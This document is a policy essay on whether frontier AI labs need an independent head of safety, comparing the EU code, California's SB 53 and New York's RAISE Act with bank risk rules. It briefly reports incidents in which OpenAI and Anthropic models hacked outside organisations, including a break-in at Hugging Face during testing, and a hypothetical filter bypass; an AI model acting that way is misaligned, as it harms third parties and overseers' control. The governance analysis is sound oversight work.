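No AI law in the European Union, California or New York requires a frontier lab to appoint an independent head of safety, and Congress has passed no law on how these labs govern themselves. A voluntary EU code comes closest. It gives a chief risk officer as an example of who might monitor a lab's risks, and bars that person from also running research or product development, but signatories can still choose a different arrangement. California requires large labs to publish how they govern themselves, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but both states let the labs decide what those arrangements are.

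### Four roles in the EU code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't specify who inside the company should do this work. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced models and could do widespread harm to public health, safety or society, whereas in banking the term means a risk that could damage the whole financial system.

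The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, is more specific. Commitment 8 of its Safety and Security chapter divides the work into four roles. Labs may assign these roles to suit their structure, but the code also describes one arrangement in detail. A lab that follows it is presumed to comply with this part of the code.

| Role | Work | Who holds it in the detailed arrangement |
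|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |
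| Oversight | Overseeing how the lab assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, or an independent council or board |

The first three roles resemble a bank's three lines of defence, and the fourth resembles that of its board risk committee.

The monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, and the code gives research and product development as examples. This rule against dual hatting is narrower than the Basel Committee's. Under the code, a lab's chief financial officer could probably also be its chief risk officer, because she doesn't build models.

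The code is weaker on direct access to the board. In the detailed arrangement, the auditor reports to the directors or another independent body, but the monitoring executive has no guaranteed access to either. A chief risk officer in that role who thinks a launch is too dangerous may therefore have to wait for the auditor to discover the dispute. Commitment 8 also has no rules on private meetings with directors, who can dismiss the monitoring executive, or whether a dismissal must be announced.

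Its provision on resources suits AI labs better than the banking rules do. A lab's management bodies must monitor whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If OpenAI's former Superalignment team had worked under this rule, managers would have had to consider the team's complaints about computing power. However, "management bodies" includes top executives as well as outside directors, so the chief executive could still have a large say in the result.

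Under Commitment 8, labs are also expected to promote a healthy risk culture. Examples include giving risk staff "sufficient independence" to assess dangers without bias, and not punishing people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The second example wouldn't clearly cover a head of safety who lost her job after taking her concerns only to the chief executive.

### How much force the code has

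The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it is an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signing it should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that companies that don't adhere to the code have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

The rule against dual hatting is therefore optional, since a lab can decline to sign the code, or sign it and assign the four roles differently. If a signatory let its head of research monitor the risks of her own work, it would lose the presumption and have to persuade regulators that the arrangement suited its structure. Regulators couldn't fine it just for having no chief risk officer, because the AI Act doesn't require one. They would need to show that the lab had failed in a duty the Act does impose, such as assessing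 and reducing systemic risks.

That makes the rule much weaker than binding law, but it still has some practical force. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before EU regulators, says he thinks these regulators expect companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, even a company that refused to sign may have to explain who does the monitoring.

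OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Euronews, 2025), which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign any of it and was still not on the Commission's list in September 2026. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

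Kaplan's objection to Commitment 8 has some support in the text of the Act. The commitment's legal basis is Article 55 and a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act that mentions "accountability and governance processes" as an example of good risk management. That phrase is much less specific than a rule on which executive may also run research. But a lab can hardly assess its risks reliably if nobody has the job of challenging the people who build its models, so the drafters could reasonably treat the rule as a way of carrying out the duty in Article 55. Meta also remains free to show that it has a better method.

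### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that deals with general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

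These powers could help the AI Office check whether a head of safety is independent. It could ask a lab for its organisation chart, the minutes of a board meeting and the messages in which a safety executive objected to a launch. An outsider with only the lab's published framework can't tell whether anyone considered the objection.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risks. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about two incidents in which their models had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, named the topics as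 security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't mention who in each company was responsible for risk, though that would be a natural question when investigating why a test went wrong.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. But the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the AI Office could examine how a lab decided to release a model but would struggle to examine how it decided to keep a dangerous test running, as OpenAI staff did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

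The code's signatories have agreed to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so the AI Office can argue that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a wider duty than the Act alone imposes. The companies would probably reply that a voluntary code can't widen the scope of a law. The Commission has not yet had to defend its view in court.

The AI Office has also launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog post. A worried employee could now tell the AI Office directly, but this is a poor substitute for a risk officer whose job includes telling the directors early enough to prevent harm.

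### Can one vice president run both research and safety?

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. OpenAI has signed the code, so her post can be checked against the wording of Commitment 8.

Glaese seems a poor fit for support and monitoring, because her title includes "research" and the code bars the monitoring executive from responsibility for research.

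OpenAI could reply that the bar doesn't apply to Glaese because of the kind of research she runs. The code covers only core business activities that may produce systemic risk, so the bar might not apply to an executive whose researchers worked purely on making models safer. It isn't clear from outside how OpenAI divides research between Glaese and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. But Chen wanted to integrate safety work with the development of new models, which makes a clear division less likely. Safety research can also make models more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as a safety technique and helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

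A better reply is that Glaese is a risk owner. For that role, the code calls for an executive who runs research, so her two responsibilities would count in her favour, because a head of research who is responsible for the risks can't treat them as someone else's problem.

OpenAI would then need somebody else to do the monitoring. The obvious candidate is Saachi Jain, who leads the assessment of severe risks and isn't known to run the development of new models. But her rank may be too low. The code calls for a member of the "management body in its executive function", which it defines as a corporate organ that sets strategy and runs the company from day to day. Jain is probably three levels below the chief executive, so she is unlikely to belong to that body. However, the code's own examples include a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", and vice presidents at large American companies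 often rank well below the top executives, so the drafters may have meant the term more loosely than they defined it.

Jain also reports to Glaese, so she would be monitoring her own boss. The code doesn't forbid this, because it limits the responsibilities of the monitoring executive but not those of the executive above her. The OCC is stricter on this point and bars front line executives from overseeing risk managers. A regulator could argue that monitoring by a subordinate isn't real monitoring, but it would have to rely on the code's purpose and its brief reference to independence.

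Alternatively, OpenAI could give the role to its general counsel or chief information security officer, who already help maintain its Frontier Governance Framework. Either would probably be senior enough. But the monitoring role includes conducting risk assessments, and a lawyer would need Jain's team to tell her whether a biology test was hard enough. OpenAI would have to make that team report to her, at least for risk assessments.

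Finally, OpenAI could give up the presumption and argue that its own arrangement is suitable, using Chen's case for integrating safety work. But it would lose some of the legal certainty that companies sign the code to get.

The most natural reading is that Glaese can own the risks but can't be the executive who monitors them. Whether OpenAI follows the detailed arrangement then depends on who has that role, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly who has it.

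The same wording gives a different result for Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is probably senior enough but can't easily be the monitoring executive if he is still both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer. xAI's 2025 framework has "risk owners" who match the code's ownership role almost exactly, but it left the monitoring role empty.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people in one incident. The framework must also describe the company's internal governance practices for making sure the framework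 is carried out.

The law doesn't require a company's governance practices to include a head of safety, a board committee or a separation between research and risk. A company could write that its chief executive makes every decision after consulting people of his choice, and that would probably count as a description of its governance.

However, SB 53 can make a voluntary protection binding, because it requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. If a lab's framework says that only the board can dismiss the head of safety, and the chief executive dismisses her without the board, the lab has broken the law. California's attorney general can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

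SB 53 could also make the EU code's rule against dual hatting enforceable in California. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample document that the AI testing organisation METR (2025) wrote for labs, draws mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53, and has a section on who is responsible for risk. If a lab used one document for both laws and included the EU rule in it, California's attorney general could enforce that commitment. Because of this, a lab's lawyers may advise it to describe its governance vaguely.

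The protection has two other weaknesses. A lab can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It might be able to drop the promise on Monday, dismiss the officer on Tuesday and explain the change weeks later. The penalty is also small. For a lab with annual sales of $50 billion, a single violation could cost $1 million in California, while the maximum fine under the EU's 3% rule would be

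$$0.03 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$1.5\text{ billion}.$$

SB 53 helps staff who report a danger more directly. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include any head of safety. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation.

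The company must also share these reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board therefore largely reflect a legal duty, and the directors of every other large developer should be receiving similar updates.

This is the closest thing in American AI law to a direct line to the board, but it is slow. A report made just after one update could take almost three months to reach the directors, by which time the lab may have released the model. This route also depends on somebody complaining, unlike a chief risk officer's quarterly report. Anonymity is hard to preserve at the top of a lab. If only four people have seen a worrying test result, the chief executive can probably guess which of them reported it.

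The law also forbids retaliation against a head of safety who reports a sufficiently serious concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate. If she sues after losing her job and shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a strong protection that most banks' risk officers would welcome. But a lawsuit can take years, while a required board vote could prevent the dismissal.

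SB 53 doesn't list directors among the people a head of safety may safely approach. A court might well decide that the board has authority over every employee, but relying on this would be risky. Outside safety organisations aren't on the list either, so the law offers no obvious protection for giving them confidential information, as the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed allegedly did.

A head of safety may think her testers needed three more weeks but be unable to show that the model is dangerous. Her concern may not amount to a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not have broken its framework. This kind of professional disagreement is probably the most common dispute a head of safety has with her employer, and under SB 53 the company settles it.

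### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause. Regulators would at least have known whom to contact, but neither bill required these personnel to be independent, so a lab could have chosen its head of research.

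Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, who amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The amended version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, seems to replace the clause on senior personnel with California's more general duty to describe internal governance practices. Like SB 53, it lets a lab decide who leads safety, whom that person reports to and who can dismiss them. It also appears to have no equivalent of California's anonymous channel or quarterly reports to directors.

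New York is stricter in some other ways. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The short deadline might help a head of safety indirectly, because executives would have to find out quickly what her team knew.

The RAISE Act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks, to oversee large developers. The department already requires most of the financial companies it regulates to appoint a chief information security officer who reports in writing to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year, so its staff have experience with this kind of rule. It is less clear whether the amended Act gives the new office enough power to write a similar rule for AI labs, and a lab would probably challenge one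 in court.

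## Would the banking rules work at an AI lab?

The banking rules would probably help a serious warning reach a lab's directors before a release, but they would not let the chief risk officer stop the release. The strongest objection is that much of the proposal fails at labs where a founder controls the board, because the officer would in effect report to the founder. The other objections are mostly reasons to change the design of the job. An AI lab's chief risk officer would need her own technical staff and a written duty to protect people outside the company. A lab could adopt nearly all of the six tests without waiting for a law.

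### Proposals for labs

Schuett's 2023 article on the three lines of defence includes a sample organisation chart for an AI company. The chart puts the head of alignment in the first line with the research teams, and has the chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board risk committee. Schuett considers using a lab's existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams as the second line, but thinks companies should arguably avoid this, noting that these teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility.

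In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues propose separating the people who make decisions about risk from the people who challenge those decisions. A senior manager "owns" each severe risk, meaning that manager makes the decisions about it. The chief risk officer runs the process and questions those decisions, but owns no risk. Without such an officer, they argue, managers are likely to let deadlines and performance targets override safety. A permanent staff under the officer, called the central risk function, tracks the risks and prepares reports for the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would not fit this design, because that officer approves releases.

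They also want a lab to do most of its risk work before the final training run, when no launch date is close. The lab would agree in advance on which test score triggers a safeguard and how well the safeguard must work. If the safeguard fell short, the lab would stop development until the safeguard improved.

Ben Robinson and James Ginns have proposed a similar central risk team under a chief risk officer, which would report to the board. According to a chatbot's summary of their work (*GPT-4o*, from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As), they also suggested requiring risk management offices and internal audit by law.

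The third line has had less attention. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe three things an auditor could check: how the model behaves, whether the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) work, and whether the right people make the decisions. They favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. The credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, yet it left known software flaws unpatched, and hackers exploited them in 2017.

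Experts liked these ideas early on. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed 51 people from labs, universities, nonprofits and other organisations:

- 79% of the 38 who answered the question agreed that labs should have a chief risk officer, and only one person disagreed;
- 81% of 37 wanted a board risk committee;
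- 86% of all 51 wanted an internal audit team independent of senior management.

The survey described a chief risk officer only as a senior executive responsible for risk management, so a head of research who also had that duty might have qualified. The statement on internal audit specified independence and a direct line to the board. On a scale from −2 to 2, lab employees gave the chief risk officer an average of 1.53 and internal audit 1.12, while the other respondents gave them 1.25 and 1.55. Lab employees may have liked the post more than independence, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had chosen whom to invite.

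Two years later the labs had adopted only parts of these proposals. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) scored Anthropic at 75% for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at zero. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk, while Anthropic scored 10%. All five scored zero for having a central risk function. In December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also gave xAI zero for a central risk function and for having people who can challenge management.

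Neither the survey nor the scores show that the arrangements work. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the three lines of defence model reduces risk, in any industry, and found none. The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works, since companies may copy one another.

### A finding two days before release

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Friday. Without its filters, the model would give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Under the lab's own standard, the filters may miss at most one in 100 dangerous requests. On Wednesday, a tester finds a way to word these requests that gets 30 in 100 past the filters. A proper fix would take three weeks.

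At the first lab, the head of safety reports to a vice president who also runs research.

1. **Wednesday morning.** The tester tells her team leader, who asks for a bigger sample. This sounds careful, but chance can't explain the result. If the filters missed only 1% of requests worded this way, even five misses in 100 would occur in fewer than one test in 200. The finding could stop here until after the launch, with two people aware of it.
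2. **Wednesday afternoon.** The head of safety accepts the result and asks the vice president for a delay. He is also responsible for the launch date. He may decide that few users will discover the wording, and that monitoring will catch those who do. The finding could stop here too, with perhaps five people aware of it.
3. **Thursday.** If the vice president passes it on, the finding reaches the release meeting as one line in a long summary, under "known limitations, fix in progress". The chief executive approves the release. A dozen people now know, and most of them have worked towards Friday for months.
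4. **Friday.** The lab releases the model. The directors hear about the problem at their next quarterly meeting, or from a journalist.

Bad news can get lost at this lab without anyone lying. The vice president could be right that few users would find the wording. But Campos and colleagues warn that when managers at each level have reasons to report good news, senior management may receive only a small fraction of what it needs to know. The head of safety could call a director, but she has no right to, and the vice president writes her appraisal.

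The second lab has the same tester and the same safety team inside research. It also has a chief risk officer who passes all six tests of independence and has a staff of twenty.

The finding could still get no further than the team leader on Wednesday morning. The six tests protect the officer but don't protect the tester, and none guarantees that the officer hears about the result. A separate rule in the Basel principles gives a chief risk officer access to all necessary information. A lab would need the same rule, and should let the officer's staff read test results as they come in instead of waiting for a summary.

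If the officer's staff see the result, she knows about it by noon. She asks the vice president and the chief executive for three weeks. The chief executive would often agree, because he knows that she can go to the directors that evening if he refuses, and that he would then have to defend his decision to them.

If he refuses, she calls the chair of the board risk committee, who arranges a meeting for Thursday morning. The directors first hear her alone, so she can say she thinks the vice president is guessing about how many users will find the wording. She has no other executive job, so she has no launch target. The chief executive doesn't set her bonus and can't dismiss her without the board's approval. If she leaves six months later, the company has to announce whether it removed her, and the directors who remember Thursday's meeting can ask why.

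The committee might still side with the chief executive. Part-time directors with one day to consider a technical dispute may be reluctant to overrule the people who built the model. But several people outside management would know about the problem before the release, and the minutes would show that they had accepted the risk.

The officer's powers would still have clear limits:

- She could not block the release herself. The six tests give her a hearing, not a veto, so she would need a committee with the power to halt a release, as OpenAI's has.
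- She could show that the filters miss the lab's standard, but not how many people would use the gap or what they would do with it.
- She could not get help from internal audit in time. Gomez and colleagues put even a rapid audit review at six to eight weeks.
- She could not warn the directors about a weakness that nobody had tested for.
- She could not undo a release if the lab published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone could keep a copy.
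- She might be too late to prevent harm inside the company, where staff may have been using the model for weeks.

Agreeing on the rules earlier would help a lab's head of safety more than another right to complain. If the lab had committed months before a launch to withholding any model whose filters miss more than one request in 100, the chief executive would have to ask for an exception to release such a model, which would be harder than calling the problem minor. The head of safety could also insist that final tests finish three weeks before a launch, so that the lab has time to fix any problems.

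Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a three-week delay takes up nearly a fifth of the usual gap between releases. If a lab's officer asked for a delay before every release, the lab would fall behind and its directors would soon stop listening to her. She therefore needs to save her objections for findings like this one.

### Must safety staff work inside research?

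OpenAI's case for putting safety under research is that safety staff have more influence if they take part while researchers are still building the model. This argument is partly persuasive. A tester who works with the training team can learn about a new ability the day it appears and suggest a different training method before the company has spent months on the old one. An outsider who arrives at the end can mostly just approve or reject the finished model.

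The reply is that a lab can keep those people where they are and add a small second group, much as banks do with loans. In the worked case, both labs have the same testers inside research, but the second lab also has someone who does not work for the vice president and can question his decision.

A second group needs a few people who could otherwise be making models safer, and researchers would have to explain some of their work twice. Schuett reports the complaint that the three lines are bureaucratic and costly. A lab of thirty people could reasonably decide that one officer with outside help is enough, but that would be much harder to justify at a lab with thousands of employees. The integration argument is therefore a reason to limit how many safety staff a lab moves out of research, but it doesn't justify having nobody outside.

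AI labs have a harder time than banks finding someone who can judge the risk. A bank can hire a chief risk officer from another bank, and she will have decades of data on how often property loans fail. There is no similar record for pathogens made with a chatbot's help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the speed of technical change. An independent head of safety could therefore delay a harmless model, or accept a weak test because it came with an impressive report.

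The officer doesn't need to know how to build the model. In the worked case, she needs to understand that the standard was one in 100 and the result was 30. A technically trained person from outside the lab could do that, provided the lab had set the standard beforehand. She would find it harder to judge whether the testers tried hard enough, and for questions like that she would need a few specialists on her own staff.

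Outside experts can help with some of this, but labs often restrict what they see. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. An officer inside the company could have fuller access. The lab could also recruit researchers into the officer's team, on the Basel Committee's condition that they do not oversee their own former projects.

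The shortage of experts is a serious problem and may mean that labs' first chief risk officers are not very good at the job. Even so, it would be odd to let only the people who built a model judge it. The shortage is a reason to pay the officer's staff as much as researchers and to write down standards early.

### A weak board and no supervisor

Reporting directly to the board helps a head of safety only if the directors are willing to oppose the chief executive. If they owe their seats to the chief executive, the head of safety can bring a problem to them and still expect to be overruled. This would be the case at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore choose the directors.

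Because of this objection, the proposal would not restrain a founder who controls the board. The officer can still create a written record and force the founder to give reasons, which is useful but modest. At such a company, reform has to begin with the committee. Meta's privacy committee shows that this is possible, but it took an order from the Federal Trade Commission to create it.

The objection has less force at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Both companies are better set up than most banks to receive a warning, but they have done less to make sure that somebody can deliver one.

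AI labs also have no equivalent of a bank supervisor to whom they must explain why they removed a head of safety. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a lab, but no rule requires the lab to tell the Office when the head of safety leaves.

A lab could choose a substitute for the bank supervisor. OpenAI could explain the removal of its head of safety to California's attorney general, who already has the right to meet its senior managers every quarter. Anthropic could explain a removal to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In either case, the departing officer should be able to send her own account, since the company's version may leave out the dispute. Either substitute would be better than no explanation but weaker than bank supervision, because the attorney general's office has no examiners who know the lab well and the Trust can do little except change the directors.

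Unlike a bank, a lab has no depositors who might panic if it published the details. Its share price might fall, and it would have to leave out security secrets and personal matters, but it could usually publish a short explanation without risking the company's survival. The lack of a supervisor therefore rules out only the confidential half of Basel's disclosure rule, and a lab can partly make up for that by telling the public more than a bank would.

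### Whose losses does the officer count?

A bank's chief risk officer mainly guards the bank's own solvency. This protects outsiders fairly well, because a solvent bank can repay its depositors. An AI lab's solvency protects outsiders much less, because its model could help someone start an epidemic while the lab stayed in business.

Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion, and releasing a model now adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of harm to other people. A delay that would remove this risk costs the lab $1 billion. The lab can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss from the accident is at most

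$$0.001 \times \$500\text{ billion} = \$0.5\text{ billion}.$$

An officer who protects only the company should therefore support the release. But the expected harm to the public is

$$0.001 \times \$2\text{ trillion} = \$2\text{ billion},$$

which is twice the cost of the delay. Perfect independence wouldn't help. The officer could report to the board, meet it privately and have complete job security, and still give the wrong advice because her job was to protect the company.

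A lab that copied the bank's version of the post could realistically end up with an officer who watches for risks to the company rather than harm to people. Schuett observed in 2023 that risk teams at large technology companies mostly watched for business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. International standards also differ on what counts as risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition for frontier AI.

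The choice of definition changes what counts as dealing with a risk. A bank that fears a fall in property prices can make itself safer by selling some of its loans or buying protection against defaults, which passes the risk to someone else. If a lab buys insurance against lawsuits over a pathogen, it protects its own money, but just as many people would fall ill. Ziosi and colleagues therefore do not count such transfers as risk mitigation.

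A lab can fix much of this by rewriting the officer's job description. It should require her to assess harm to people, including those who have never used the company's products, and to report those harms separately from losses to the company. This would be easier at OpenAI, whose agreement with California already requires its directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety.

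The officer's job description can't determine how much harm is acceptable. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should decide this through a democratic process, as the US aviation authority does when it limits catastrophic failures in aircraft to less than one per billion flight hours. Until a regulator does the same for AI, the officer can tell the board that a risk to the public exceeds the lab's own limit, but not that the public would accept that limit.

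### Could the post make researchers careless?

Pernell and colleagues suggested that appointing a chief risk officer may have made banks' trading desks less careful. Schuett reports a similar worry about the three lines of defence: if several people are in charge of a risk, each may assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

Suppose a lab's researchers find 90% of serious faults before release, so that 10% get through. The lab then adds a second line that catches half of whatever the researchers miss. If the researchers keep up their work, only 5% get through. But if they relax because the risk team will check, and their own rate falls to 80%, the share that gets through is

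$$(1 - 0.8) \times 0.5 = 10\%,$$

which is no better than before. If it falls any further, the new officer has made the lab less safe, and the lab may feel safer because it has one.

These numbers are invented, so the officer should collect real ones by recording how many faults the first line finds before her team starts looking. If that number drops while her team's rises, the researchers may be leaving the work to her. Campos and colleagues' risk owners would help too, because a named senior manager would remain responsible for each risk and could not blame the officer for approving it.

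Some bank officers treated the risk limit as room to use up. A lab's officer could also come to treat a safety threshold this way and recommend releasing every model that falls just short of it. Her job description should say that a threshold is not a target, and her bonus should not depend on how many models the lab releases.

The risk of carelessness is not a reason to reject the proposal, because a lab can watch for it and correct it. But it is a strong argument against appointing an officer for show, because a chief risk officer with a title and no staff would catch almost nothing and might still make researchers less careful.

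### What a lab could adopt without a law

A board could adopt four of the six tests at its next meeting. It could resolve that the head of safety reports directly to its risk committee, that the committee meets with her every quarter without other executives present, that only the board can appoint or remove her, and that the compensation committee sets her pay and the board approves her budget. The private meetings would take perhaps an hour each, and votes on removal would be rare.

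The ban on a second executive job would take longer to adopt, because a lab whose chief scientist or head of research is also its head of safety would have to find somebody else for the safety role. Companies with this much money should be able to do that in a few months. Until then, the lab could at least take the final say on risk assessments away from anyone with a launch target.

A lab could also promise to announce any removal of its head of safety immediately and to explain it briefly. But only a government can create a supervisor with legal powers, like the one a bank faces, that hears both sides and can order the company to change.

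Another weakness of voluntary rules is that the people they restrain can repeal them, even where California's law makes a published promise binding. The lab could make repeal harder by announcing any change to these protections immediately and waiting 90 days before it takes effect. The old rules would then still cover an officer already in a dispute.
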